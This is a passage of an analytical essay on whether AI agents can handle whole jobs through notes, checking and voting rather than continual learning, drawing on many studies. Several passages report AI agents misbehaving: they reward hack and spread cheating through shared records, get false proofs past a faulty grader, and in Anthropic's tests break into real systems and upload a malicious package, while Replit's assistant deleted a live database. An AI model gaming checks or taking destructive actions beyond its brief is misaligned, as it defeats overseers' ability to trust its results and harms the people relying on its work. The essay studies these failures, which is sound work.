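Byrnes answers with another thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it, and then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it would fail at hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another, and a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices. In any one run, information moves in only one direction through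 a network's fixed number of layers, so on every run the model has to work up from words to matrices to eigenvectors before it can write anything useful. In his view, the model's own notes don't help, because they are just more textbook. A student who spends weeks on the same books changes as she reads, and afterwards her notes make sense to her. If she had been given those notes at the start of the course, she would still have needed the weeks of study.

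One critic thinks a model can overcome the limit by writing. A conclusion the model reaches in its last layer can return to the first layer as words, and reinforcement learning could train it to phrase explanations so that its early layers can interpret them quickly. The critic admits that current models are probably bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient. Byrnes says nobody has done the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch on filtered text.

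The answer matters less for office work. An accountant who joins a new firm rarely has to learn anything like linear algebra. She needs to know which familiar rules apply to which client, and a model already has those rules in its weights. Byrnes similarly thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do a typical eight-hour programming task without learning anything, just by recombining what they knew. His argument for learning on the job applies more strongly to workplaces with a complicated structure of their own, such as private codebases full of interlocking parts that nobody has described on the internet. Those workplaces are an exception, and many large companies have a codebase of this kind.

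### Positions in between

The commentator Vladimir Nesov thinks people use "continual learning" for two different things. One is a practically unlimited context window with little loss of quality, which he thought likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. The other is a solution to the "first day on the job" problem, so that an AI gets good at the peculiarities of one workplace. Nesov expects this to need reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things that a particular copy of a model deals with. Until then, a model might have a complete record of its time at a firm and still handle the firm's peculiarities no better than a new employee.

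Epoch AI is more optimistic about very long context, which it describes as "an angle of attack on continual learning". It reports that context windows have been growing thirtyfold a year. At that pace, a million-token window would grow in about nine months to 13 million tokens, the amount that a video editor's first six months might fill. Given Nesov's distinction, this might still disappoint an employer, because the window would hold everything that happened in those six months, but experienced editors are valuable for what they have learned from those months.

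Patel doubts that such a window is practical. In his example, Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, each token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the editor's six months would need more than four terabytes, though he acknowledges that engineers have several ways of shrinking this. Training stores an average of only 0.075 bits in the weights for each token of text, about 35 million times less. Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, because people turn experience into intuitions instead of keeping every observation available.

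Seth Herd, who has written about memory in language models, expects notes and modest changes to the weights to work together. In a reply to *Prosaic Continual Learning*, he suggests that a firm could train its own copy of a model on the few skills its work requires, then remove whatever is confidential and pass the rest to the developer. The next general model would arrive with those skills, and the firm could train its copy on more specialised ones. Herd says catastrophic forgetting is a problem when adding many new skills at once but not when adding a few to a local copy, though he calls his evidence anecdotal. If he is right, companies won't have to choose between workarounds and learning in the weights, and will use each as far as it is profitable.

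Another reader of the same post thinks that notes will be enough for weak AGI but not for strong AGI. Notes allow very precise work, but they take up room in working memory, and someone who relies on them too much starts "to feel like a goldfish". Experts know their field without looking it up. On reliable knowledge work, this view is closer to Wilson's than to Patel's, because most office jobs require competence rather than world-leading expertise.

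### Does local knowledge require new weights?

Patel argues that jobs depend on local knowledge and that a model with fixed weights can't acquire it. The first claim is plainly true, but whether the second holds depends on what the knowledge is.

Much of what a worker learns on the job consists of facts. For example, a guest spells her name with one *n*, a client wants letters in German, and the accounts close in March. Each of these fits on one line in a file, which is a better place for it than the model's weights because someone can correct the line when the client changes their mind. The reason for a past decision is also a fact. When Claude Code undid Patel's optimisation, it lacked a sentence explaining why the optimisation was there.

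Other knowledge is hard to state but easy to show with examples. The biologist may be unable to say exactly what makes a dot a macrophage, but she can label some slides, and a model can take those labelled examples into its context window. Patel's essay writing supports this more than he seems to recognise. His outline didn't teach the model his style, but a few of his own paragraphs did. The model lost the style at the end of the session only because the examples weren't saved. Software could save each rejected draft with the version he preferred and load both the next time. Nathan Lambert had this in mind when he called the problem one of systems in Interconnects.

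The same could work for transcripts. An hour of conversation is roughly 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, so the raw and edited versions together take 24,000. Fifty such pairs make 1.2 million tokens, slightly more than Anthropic's largest context window, but the assistant would probably need only the most relevant ones. Patel describes rewording his instructions but not giving the assistant such pairs, so his disappointment is weak evidence of how well that would work.

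That leaves tacit skill, which a person has but can't usefully write down and others don't get from looking at examples. Playing the saxophone is a clear case, and office work has others, such as sensing that an interview has begun to drag or knowing how hard to push a supplier. But the students in Patel's comparison have never touched the instrument, whereas a model has been trained on an enormous amount of edited prose before it gets its first transcript. It is more like a professional saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band, who needs the set list, the keys and a warning that the drummer speeds up, all of which notes convey well. If the skill itself is missing from the model's weights, Patel is probably right that no notes will supply it. Tests of whether systems with notes improve with practice can show how often that happens.

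Changing a model's weights would not automatically let it learn on the job either, as Patel acknowledges in later essays. The programming tool Cursor has a feature that keeps learning from its users, but it learns only which suggested edits they accept, and it uses more than 400 million requests a day to do so, while a single podcast host could offer fifty corrections. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much better at learning from small amounts of data in recent years. Models do that best inside the context window, so for now the quickest way to teach one a local habit is to put the information there and leave the weights unchanged.

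Cost is also an obstacle for small customers. Patel estimates that if personal knowledge required a full set of altered weights, one person's private copy could be over a hundred times less efficient to run than a model shared by thousands. A bank with thousands of employees could keep its own copy in steady use, but a podcast host with a few transcripts a week could not.

Patel's argument is strongest when it concerns whole jobs, as it did when he made it in August 2026. An editor's work mixes facts, examples and tacit judgements, often within a single task. An assistant that handled the facts and examples perfectly would still need a person for the tacit judgements, and that person would have to know which parts of the work to take back. Nobody knows how much of a job would still need a person, because nobody has sorted a real worker's daily judgements by type.

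## Whether errors compound, and what checking can repair

An AI agent that can do every part of a job may still fail at the whole job, because it has many parts and a mistake in one can spoil the others. Brandon Wilson expects cheap computation to allow enough checking to make up for this. Whether he is right depends on simple arithmetic and on how models fail in practice.

Consider the tax return of a small business, one of Dwarkesh Patel's test cases. Suppose an agent prepares it in 100 steps, such as finding a receipt, reading the amount or choosing a category. Suppose also that each step goes wrong 1 percent of the time, that the errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the return. The chance of a correct return is then

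0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so an agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step gets nearly two returns in three wrong. To get 99 percent of returns right, it would need an error rate of about 0.01 percent a step, which is a hundred times lower.

Checking can close much of this gap. If a separate program catches and repairs 90 percent of the errors, only 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong, and the chance of a correct return rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A second check that caught 90 percent of the errors the first one missed would raise it to 99 percent. Neither check has to be excellent, as long as the two don't tend to miss the same errors.

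The same arithmetic means that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the jobs an agent can finish, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If accuracy per step is p, an agent can complete ln s / ln p steps with a success rate of s. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore increases the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing from 69 to 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, even though the agent could do jobs ten times as long.

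### Mistakes that heal, and mistakes that don't

Few mistakes in office work do serious harm immediately. A receipt in the wrong category does no harm if someone catches it before the tax return is filed. Suppose each later step has a 10 percent chance of catching and fixing any given earlier mistake. Early mistakes then have dozens of chances to be fixed, and only those made in the last few steps are likely to remain. The return is correct about 90 percent of the time, the same as with the first check.

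On a longer job of 1,000 steps, an agent with no checks would almost never succeed, and one with the 90 percent check would succeed 37 percent of the time. An agent that keeps finding its old mistakes would still succeed about 90 percent of the time, because the number of recent, undiscovered errors doesn't grow with the length of the job. The ability to notice and undo earlier mistakes can therefore help more than a large improvement in accuracy.

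Correcting errors afterwards, however, does not help with acts that nobody can undo. Suppose that five of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as paying a supplier or submitting the return. If each goes right 99 percent of the time, all five go right only 0.99⁵, or 95 percent, of the time. Replit's coding assistant failed at such a step when it deleted the live database. These steps have to be checked before the agent acts, and catching 90 percent of errors then would raise the chance that all five go right to 99.5 percent. It makes sense for a firm to have a person approve every payment, even if nobody rereads the receipts for stationery.

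One error may also lead to others. Suppose the first mistake raises the error rate at every later step from 1 to 5 percent, perhaps because the agent treats one wrongly categorised receipt as a precedent for the next. The chance of a flawless return is still 37 percent, because the additional errors occur only in returns that already contain one, but the average number of errors per return rises from 1 to about 2.5. The additional errors are hard to spot because a reviewer looking for inconsistencies would find that the agent had treated the same supplier in the same way throughout.

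### Do agents have a half-life?

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate on a task of t minutes is

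S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a task becomes twice as long, the agent's chance of success is squared. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Under the model, an agent can reach 80 percent success on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent success and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given how noisy the data were. The 99 percent level comes at about a seventieth of the half-life, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds.

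Ord's explanation is essentially the same as the tax return example. A task consists of many smaller ones, the agent has to succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovers from a failure. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they had about a 50 percent success rate on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant, that would imply about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they were still above 20 percent. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes, but the results also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

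The constant risk did not survive closer analysis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord accepted new work by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k sets how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. On this curve, agents do better than Ord first thought on tasks longer than their half-life and worse on shorter ones. With k at 0.6, the agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about three seconds or less.

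That figure is not much use as a forecast, because METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent task length twenty times as long. Ord calls these lengths "deeply uncertain", so the data are least informative at the reliability many employers need.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves like these can't establish that agents get safer as they work, even when the risk of error appears to fall. If half of all jobs had an error rate of 0.1 percent a step and the other half 5 percent, the average success rate would be 51 percent for jobs of 50 steps and 46 percent for jobs of 100. A constant risk fitted to the 50-step figure would predict only 26 percent at 100 steps. The risk seems to fall sharply with length, although it is constant within every job, because the hard jobs fail early and nearly all the remaining successes are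 on easy ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that the same curve can even arise when the risk rises within every job.

Repeated runs of a task help separate the two explanations, because if tasks differ in difficulty, runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao reanalysed METR's data this way and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For several of the strongest models, the estimates suggested that it rises. The estimates rest on several assumptions, including that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

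Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step needs the previous answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ran 100 chains eight times each in two versions, one with 24 steps and one that continued to 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the task continued to 96. The longer list of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop for Qwen3-8B and about half for the second model, though Qwen3-8B's prompt had grown by only 144 tokens.

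These were small models doing artificial sums, but the same problem could affect the tax return. A firm that measures a 1 percent error rate on separate steps may find a higher rate when an agent does all 100 together. Restarting from a correct intermediate value may help. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at the midpoint and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to the level of a short task. This requires somebody to know that the midpoint value is correct.

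### Why one mistake can lead to another

The classic result on compounding errors comes from robotics, where a program can learn to steer a car by copying an expert. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if such a program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into, it may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert driver rarely drifts towards the ditch, so the demonstrations contain little about how to steer away from it. Once the program has drifted, it faces situations the demonstrations barely covered and may be wrong at every remaining step. The T²ε arises because the program has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and that mistake can lead to up to T errors.

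With this kind of compounding, a job twice as long can have four times as many errors. If the tax agent got every step wrong after its first mistake, it would make 37 errors on average instead of one. The theorem describes the worst case and does not predict what a typical program will do. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no imitation learning method can avoid this worst case without further assumptions, even if the learner can consult the expert along the way.

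The most helpful assumption is that the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. Each mistake then adds only a limited amount, u, to the total error, and Ross and colleagues show that the total can be held to about uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length, T. In their method, DAgger, the program drives, the expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and those answers are added to the training data. After several rounds, the data includes many examples of how to recover from the program's own mistakes.

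Language models also start by learning to imitate human text, and Sinha and colleagues tested whether their mistakes compound too. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. Each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models they tested this way, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

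The models also became less accurate with each turn. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so the decline was not just a wrong total being carried forward. To find the cause, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. With no errors in the record, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did, and larger models were no less affected. This is probably because a model trained to produce the most probable continuation of a text will follow a series of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

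The effect disappeared in models trained to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in a single response. GPT-5 completed 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy, while some large models without written reasoning could not complete more than six. For models that didn't reason at length, removing old turns from the context window helped more than asking them to check their own answers.

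Both Ord's first model and the worst case in robotics therefore overstate how inevitable it is that errors compound. In Sinha's experiment, one way of training caused errors to lead to more errors, and another removed that effect. But adding numbers is a very forgiving test of recovery, since the next addition is done the same way whether or not the last was right. An agent that is wrong about which of two companies it is preparing a return for has to notice the mistake before it can recover.

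### How far repeated attempts can go

A common way to turn computation into reliability is to have a model attempt a task until an attempt passes a test. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p. Right answers always pass, and wrong ones pass at rate f. Out of N attempts, about Np are right and pass. Another N(1 − p) are wrong, and N(1 − p)f of these pass as well. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

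Np / (Np + N(1 − p)f) = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Making more attempts raises the chance that one will pass the check, but it doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

If the test lets through a tenth of wrong answers and the model is right half the time on routine work, 91 percent of accepted answers are right. If the model is right only a tenth of the time on hard work, the figure falls to 53 percent. For 99 percent of accepted answers to be right, the test could let through about 1 percent of wrong answers on the routine work but only about 0.1 percent on the hard work.

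More attempts can even make accepted answers less accurate when tasks vary in difficulty. In an equal mix of the two kinds just described, 81 percent of accepted answers are right if the model gets one attempt at each task. That falls to 72 percent if it keeps trying until it has an accepted answer for every task. Most of the easy tasks pass on the first attempt, so the later acceptances come largely from the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

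*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this pattern in programming. The researchers had models write at least 200 solutions to each of a set of small problems, accepted those that passed the ordinary tests, and then ran much more thorough tests on those. The accepted solutions from weaker models were more often faulty. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalized each faulty solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It was sometimes zero, because the model was too likely to produce a faulty solution that passed the ordinary tests.

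The models in that study are old, but the formula applies to any model. Current models have a higher p, so they end up more accurate with the same imperfect test. More computation cannot supply a test that recognises the error in question. A host can't spot the transcript assistant's dropped "not" without the recording, so f is close to 1 and the formula gives roughly p, the accuracy of an unchecked transcript.

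### Voting, and a million moves without an error

Voting needs no test at all. The software runs the model several times on the same question and takes the most popular answer. In one version, it keeps going until one answer is k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

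as Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*.

Repeated voting can correct independent errors with little compute. If the tax agent repeats each step until one answer leads by two votes, and each vote is 99 percent accurate, the error rate falls to 0.01 percent per step, low enough to get 99 percent of returns right. This takes slightly more than two runs per step on average. A job of a million steps would need a lead of four.

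The benefit of voting depends on the errors being independent. If the agent's errors all come from one step in the hundred, which it always gets wrong because it has misunderstood the rule on home offices, its average accuracy is still 99 percent, but every vote on that step will be for the same wrong answer and no return will be correct. Voting favors the model's most common answer even when that answer is wrong, and requiring a larger lead strengthens the effect. If the right answer gets 40 percent of the votes against a single rival, it has a 23 percent chance of winning when the required lead is three votes, and less than a 2 percent chance when the required lead is ten.

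Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with a system called MAKER. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models failed completely beyond about six disks, which takes 63 moves. MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model that doesn't reason at length.

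It did so by treating each move as a separate job. A fresh run of the model received the general strategy, the previous move and the present position of the disks, and produced one move and the resulting position. The software repeated this for each move until one answer led by three votes. It also threw away any response that was very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never both got the same move wrong. The full run contained a few strangely difficult moves, one of which took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the suspicious responses reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

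The result shows that a small error rate per step does not doom a very long job, which is a real point in Wilson's favour. But the known rules of the puzzle did much of the work:

- The position of the disks contains everything the next run needs to know, so the software could discard the history and any confusion in it.
- Each move had one right answer in a fixed format, so a simple program could count the votes.
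- The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and work out how large a lead they needed.

A tax return offers less of this. Two accountants may put the same laptop in different categories and both be right. The current state of the job includes an email from last March in which the owner said the van was partly for private use, and somebody has to realise that the email matters before they can pass it on to the next run. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and say they tested only execution. They leave open whether all important problems can be divided into small enough steps at a reasonable cost.

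But isolation also prevents recovery from errors, because a run given only the current position has no history showing that something went wrong earlier. *LEAD* (2026), which tests single-step isolation on Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle with checkers, treats this as the main bottleneck.

### When a check can be trusted completely

Mathematics offers the best conditions for repeated attempts. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If it never accepts a false proof, f is 0 and the formula gives 1, whatever the value of p. If someone pays for a few thousand attempts, a model that finds a proof once in a thousand will usually return one, and any proof it returns will be correct. Wilson's strategy of substituting computation for skill therefore works almost without qualification in mathematics.

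The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that got false proofs past a faulty grading program. Even a flawless checker can verify a theorem other than the one the mathematician cared about, so a person has to read the theorem's statement, which is much quicker than reading the proof.

Parts of office work come close to this. For example, software can confirm that a balance sheet balances or that every invoice number appears exactly once. But most office work takes place in what researchers call an open environment, where nobody knows all the rules, facts and possible events in advance. A check in that environment covers only the errors its designer thought of.

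### Agents that have to live with their earlier work

Programming has better automatic checks than most professions, but errors can still escape them. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program and then extend it several times as new requirements arrived. The agents could not see the future requirements or the tests. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, so an agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it.

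None of the 15 agents completed every stage of any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages, or 28.1 percent if tests inherited from earlier stages are excluded. So nearly half of the stages where its new work was correct still failed because older features were broken. The code also deteriorated. In 77 percent of runs, complexity became increasingly concentrated in a few overgrown functions, and this happened faster than in 473 programs written by people. Instructions to write clean code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline.

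These scores make the agents look worse than they would in an office. A stage counts as a failure if a single hidden test fails, and GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of the main features at two thirds of the stages. Orlanski and colleagues also hid the tests, which removed the feedback that would let an agent find and repair its mistakes. Nobody measured how often human programmers would pass under the same conditions. The decline in quality is more worrying for workarounds, because a program can pass all its current tests while accumulating defects that make it hard to extend later.

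*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini et al., 2026) tested agents on up to 40 ordinary, independent tasks in a row, with their conversation and files carried over, and compared each result with the same task done in a fresh session. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did almost as well as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower. A long history of other work therefore doesn't have to reduce an agent's accuracy by much.

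It did make the results less dependable. In eight of nine comparisons, the share of tasks that an agent solved on every attempt fell. GPT-5.4's average on programming tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share it solved on all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

One cause was the reuse of old work. An agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. In later tasks, agents reused the script without checking whether the user had more contacts than that. Across the three models, tasks that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for tasks that used scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so the limit may not have caused the difference. But voting would not catch the error in the contacts script, because every later run starts from the same file. False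 notes can persist in the same way.

Froger and colleagues then trained a model in long sessions of this sort, starting from histories in which it had failed at about three quarters of the tasks. On programming tasks, which were not part of this training, the model lost 6 points when it worked without resets, compared with 21.9 points after ordinary training on separate tasks. After the long-session training, it also ran tests more than twice as often. The method resembles DAgger because the model practises in situations like those its own mistakes create. Developers can do this before release, so a model can get better at recovering from errors without updating its weights on the job.

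### When agents share their errors

If one agent's errors are hard to catch, a firm might add more agents to check each other. This helps only if the agents don't make the same errors, and agents that can read each other's work often do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied agents that could reward hack, meaning they could pass a test without solving the problem behind it. Some problems had either a faulty test or two tests that contradicted each other. Agents worked alone or in teams, and in the team experiments the software kept a shared record of whether each submission was accepted or rejected.

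Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The problems were set up to make cheating possible, so these figures don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

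They do show how a shared record can undermine both voting and testing. Votes from agents that have read the same bad example are no longer independent. The test also becomes less reliable, because the wrong answers it now receives are ones that have already been shown to pass. As f rises towards 1, passing the test stops being evidence that an answer is right. A firm can reduce the danger by having the checking agents work without seeing each other's answers, but they then can't learn from each other's good ideas.

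The hardest errors to repair are false assumptions underlying a whole job. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

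Such cases appear to be rare. Anthropic searched its records for others, had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first search had flagged, and found none as serious. The models were also running without the safeguards that come with the released versions, which is normal in such tests. But almost every assumption behind the tax return's 90 percent failed at once. The errors were not independent, since all four tests came from the same outside company and all the models had received the same false statement. Some of the acts were hard to undo. A reviewer who accepted the statement would have found the individual steps reasonable, and so would any number of voting copies. A check on the statement itself could have prevented the incidents. For example, a program could have tried to reach the internet before each test and stopped the test if it connected.

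## How a system remembers when the model does not change

In Anthropic's incidents, people gave the models a false statement about their surroundings. An agent that keeps notes can also write a false statement itself and keep reading it for months. Whether notes can stand in for learning depends on how well the system preserves a fact from when someone mentions it until an agent needs it, and on how it handles the fact once it stops being true.

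Suppose an agent prepares invoices for a small design firm. In February, the accountant at a museum that hires the firm writes that every invoice must have two parts, one for exhibitions and one for education, because different funds pay for them. A human bookkeeper would remember this, at least after the museum had sent back an invoice that didn't follow the rule. The agent's weights don't change, so the rule has to get from that email into the context window of every later session in which the agent bills the museum.

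### Whether the agent notes the rule

During the first session, the email is in the context window, so the agent can follow it. The software usually logs the session too, so the accountant's words stay on disk whatever the agent does. But a note is saved only if the agent decides to write one. Anthropic explains in *The components of agent memory* (2026) that the model has to judge what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

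Models often misjudge what is worth recording. In *DyadMem* (2026), a test of how well agents remember their work with particular users, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) recorded only 15.1 percent of what they should have, and only 54 percent of their entries were right. At those rates, a model with 100 facts worth keeping would record about 15 of them, along with about 13 unneeded entries.

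Recording everything doesn't help either, as Anthropic found when it had models play Pokémon Red, a long video game in which players earn badges by beating a series of opponents. Each model had a folder for notes. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 summarised the results in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). After about 10,000 steps, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had one badge and had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, item and character it met. Claude Fable 5 had four badges and nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top.

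Sonnet's records kept going out of date as the game moved on, and it spent more and more of its steps on them. At around step 10,000 it started a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine, and made no move in the game. Fable 5 left out whatever the screen already showed, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had tried out. By that standard, the museum's rule is worth noting because no new order will mention it, but the museum's address is not because every order includes it.

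Fable 5 is also better at the game, so the badges don't measure how much its notes helped. Its rules were not always well founded. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, it changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It wrote down the new timing as a rule, though the success may have been luck.

### Whether the rule survives compaction

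A busy session may fill the context window before the agent has written any notes, and after compaction the agent has only the summary. "Prepared the February invoices and answered a query from the museum" would be accurate but omit the rule. "The museum wants itemised invoices" would be worse, because the agent would mistake it for the rule in a later session.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, that a summary can lose the precise date or identifier a later action needs and still do well on general tests of recall. Repeated compaction makes such a loss more likely. If each compaction has a 90 percent chance of keeping the rule, the chance that the rule survives ten of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

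An agent can avoid this loss by saving a note outside the window early enough. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a guide to the company's engineering posts, describes a research system whose lead agent saves its plan to external memory at the start, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent's helpers may each use tens of thousands of tokens but usually return only 1,000 to 2,000, so the lead agent never sees most of what they read.

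Longer context windows postpone compaction, but each session then has to process all the text again. They may also help less than expected. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) tested agents on 147 tasks in simulated everyday apps and found no significant difference between giving an agent its full history and giving it a few thousand well-chosen tokens.

### Whether a later session finds it

In March a new session begins, and the rule is in a log, a note or both. The simplest way to find it is a keyword search for "museum". Many systems instead use a model that turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then ranks the stored records by

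score = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

where q is the list for the query and m the list for a record. The score is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. This can find the accountant's email even if it never uses the word "invoice".

*FlexA-Mem* found plain keyword search the strongest simple method for answering questions about past conversations. A system built on notes written by a model did far worse when it could load only 4,000 tokens. The log contains the accountant's own words, which a note may paraphrase poorly. Notes were more useful when agents had to complete tasks, and a running timeline written by a model seemed to account for most of that benefit.

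But an agent only searches if it has a reason to. Nothing in the museum's March order indicates a special arrangement, so an agent filling in the usual template won't look for one. The remedy is to load some text automatically at the start of every session. Claude Code does this with the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, according to 机器之心. The text has to be short because it takes up room in every session, any error in it is loaded every time, and Claude follows long instruction files less closely. It therefore works best as an index, with lines such as "Museum: special invoicing, see client file". At one line per client, a firm with 200 clients would fill all 200 lines.

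A system that chooses what to load before it knows the task can also miss the memory it needs. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test but selected six entries before it saw each puzzle. Those six included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when the framework could have supplied it.

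### Answers scattered over many documents

Search works best when a single document contains the answer. But the design firm might want to know which clients' billing rules will conflict with its new accounting software, and no email contains that. For such questions, a model can build a wiki, a set of linked pages that gather the documents' information on each subject.

Anthropic tried this on the internal files of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, enough to fill Anthropic's largest context window 420 times. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and corrected wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original files. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company. With the wiki alone, agents met at best 48 percent of the grading criteria. With search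 alone they met 53 percent, and with both they met 61 percent while using about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki was a worse source than ordinary search and was mainly useful for showing where to search. A gain of eight points on 25 questions is modest and might shrink on another set. The score of 61 percent also leaves more than a third of the criteria unmet, though without scores from Stainless employees we can't tell how far it is below what a competent person would get.

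Wikis helped more in a different test of 24 questions about the files of a corporate merger. Over half the questions required information from several documents. Agents with a wiki met 87 percent of the criteria, compared with 73 percent for agents with search alone. When one document held most of the answers, the wiki brought no clear benefit. In one case, ten documents produced a 68-page wiki that was 1.77 times as long as the documents, so reading it instead saved nothing.

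Agents that share a wiki can also overwrite each other's work, a problem familiar from databases. In a simulated acquisition, several agents wrote to one table of contract terms at the same time and erased some of each other's entries. A briefing based on that wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Anthropic had Claude study the failure and revise the instructions, so that a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57 facts. The score would probably be lower on new contracts, because Claude revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong on this task. But the improvement came from dividing the work better, without changing the model.

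### Whether the agent acts on it

Even if the software finds the note about the museum in April and places it in the context window, the agent may still send one invoice. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined 55 cases in which a memory system had retrieved the correct, most recent value of a fact. Agents acted on it in 30 cases and ignored it in 25. Better retrieval hardly changed this. In tasks that involved several facts at once, even agents with a clean transcript of everything ignored up to half of them.

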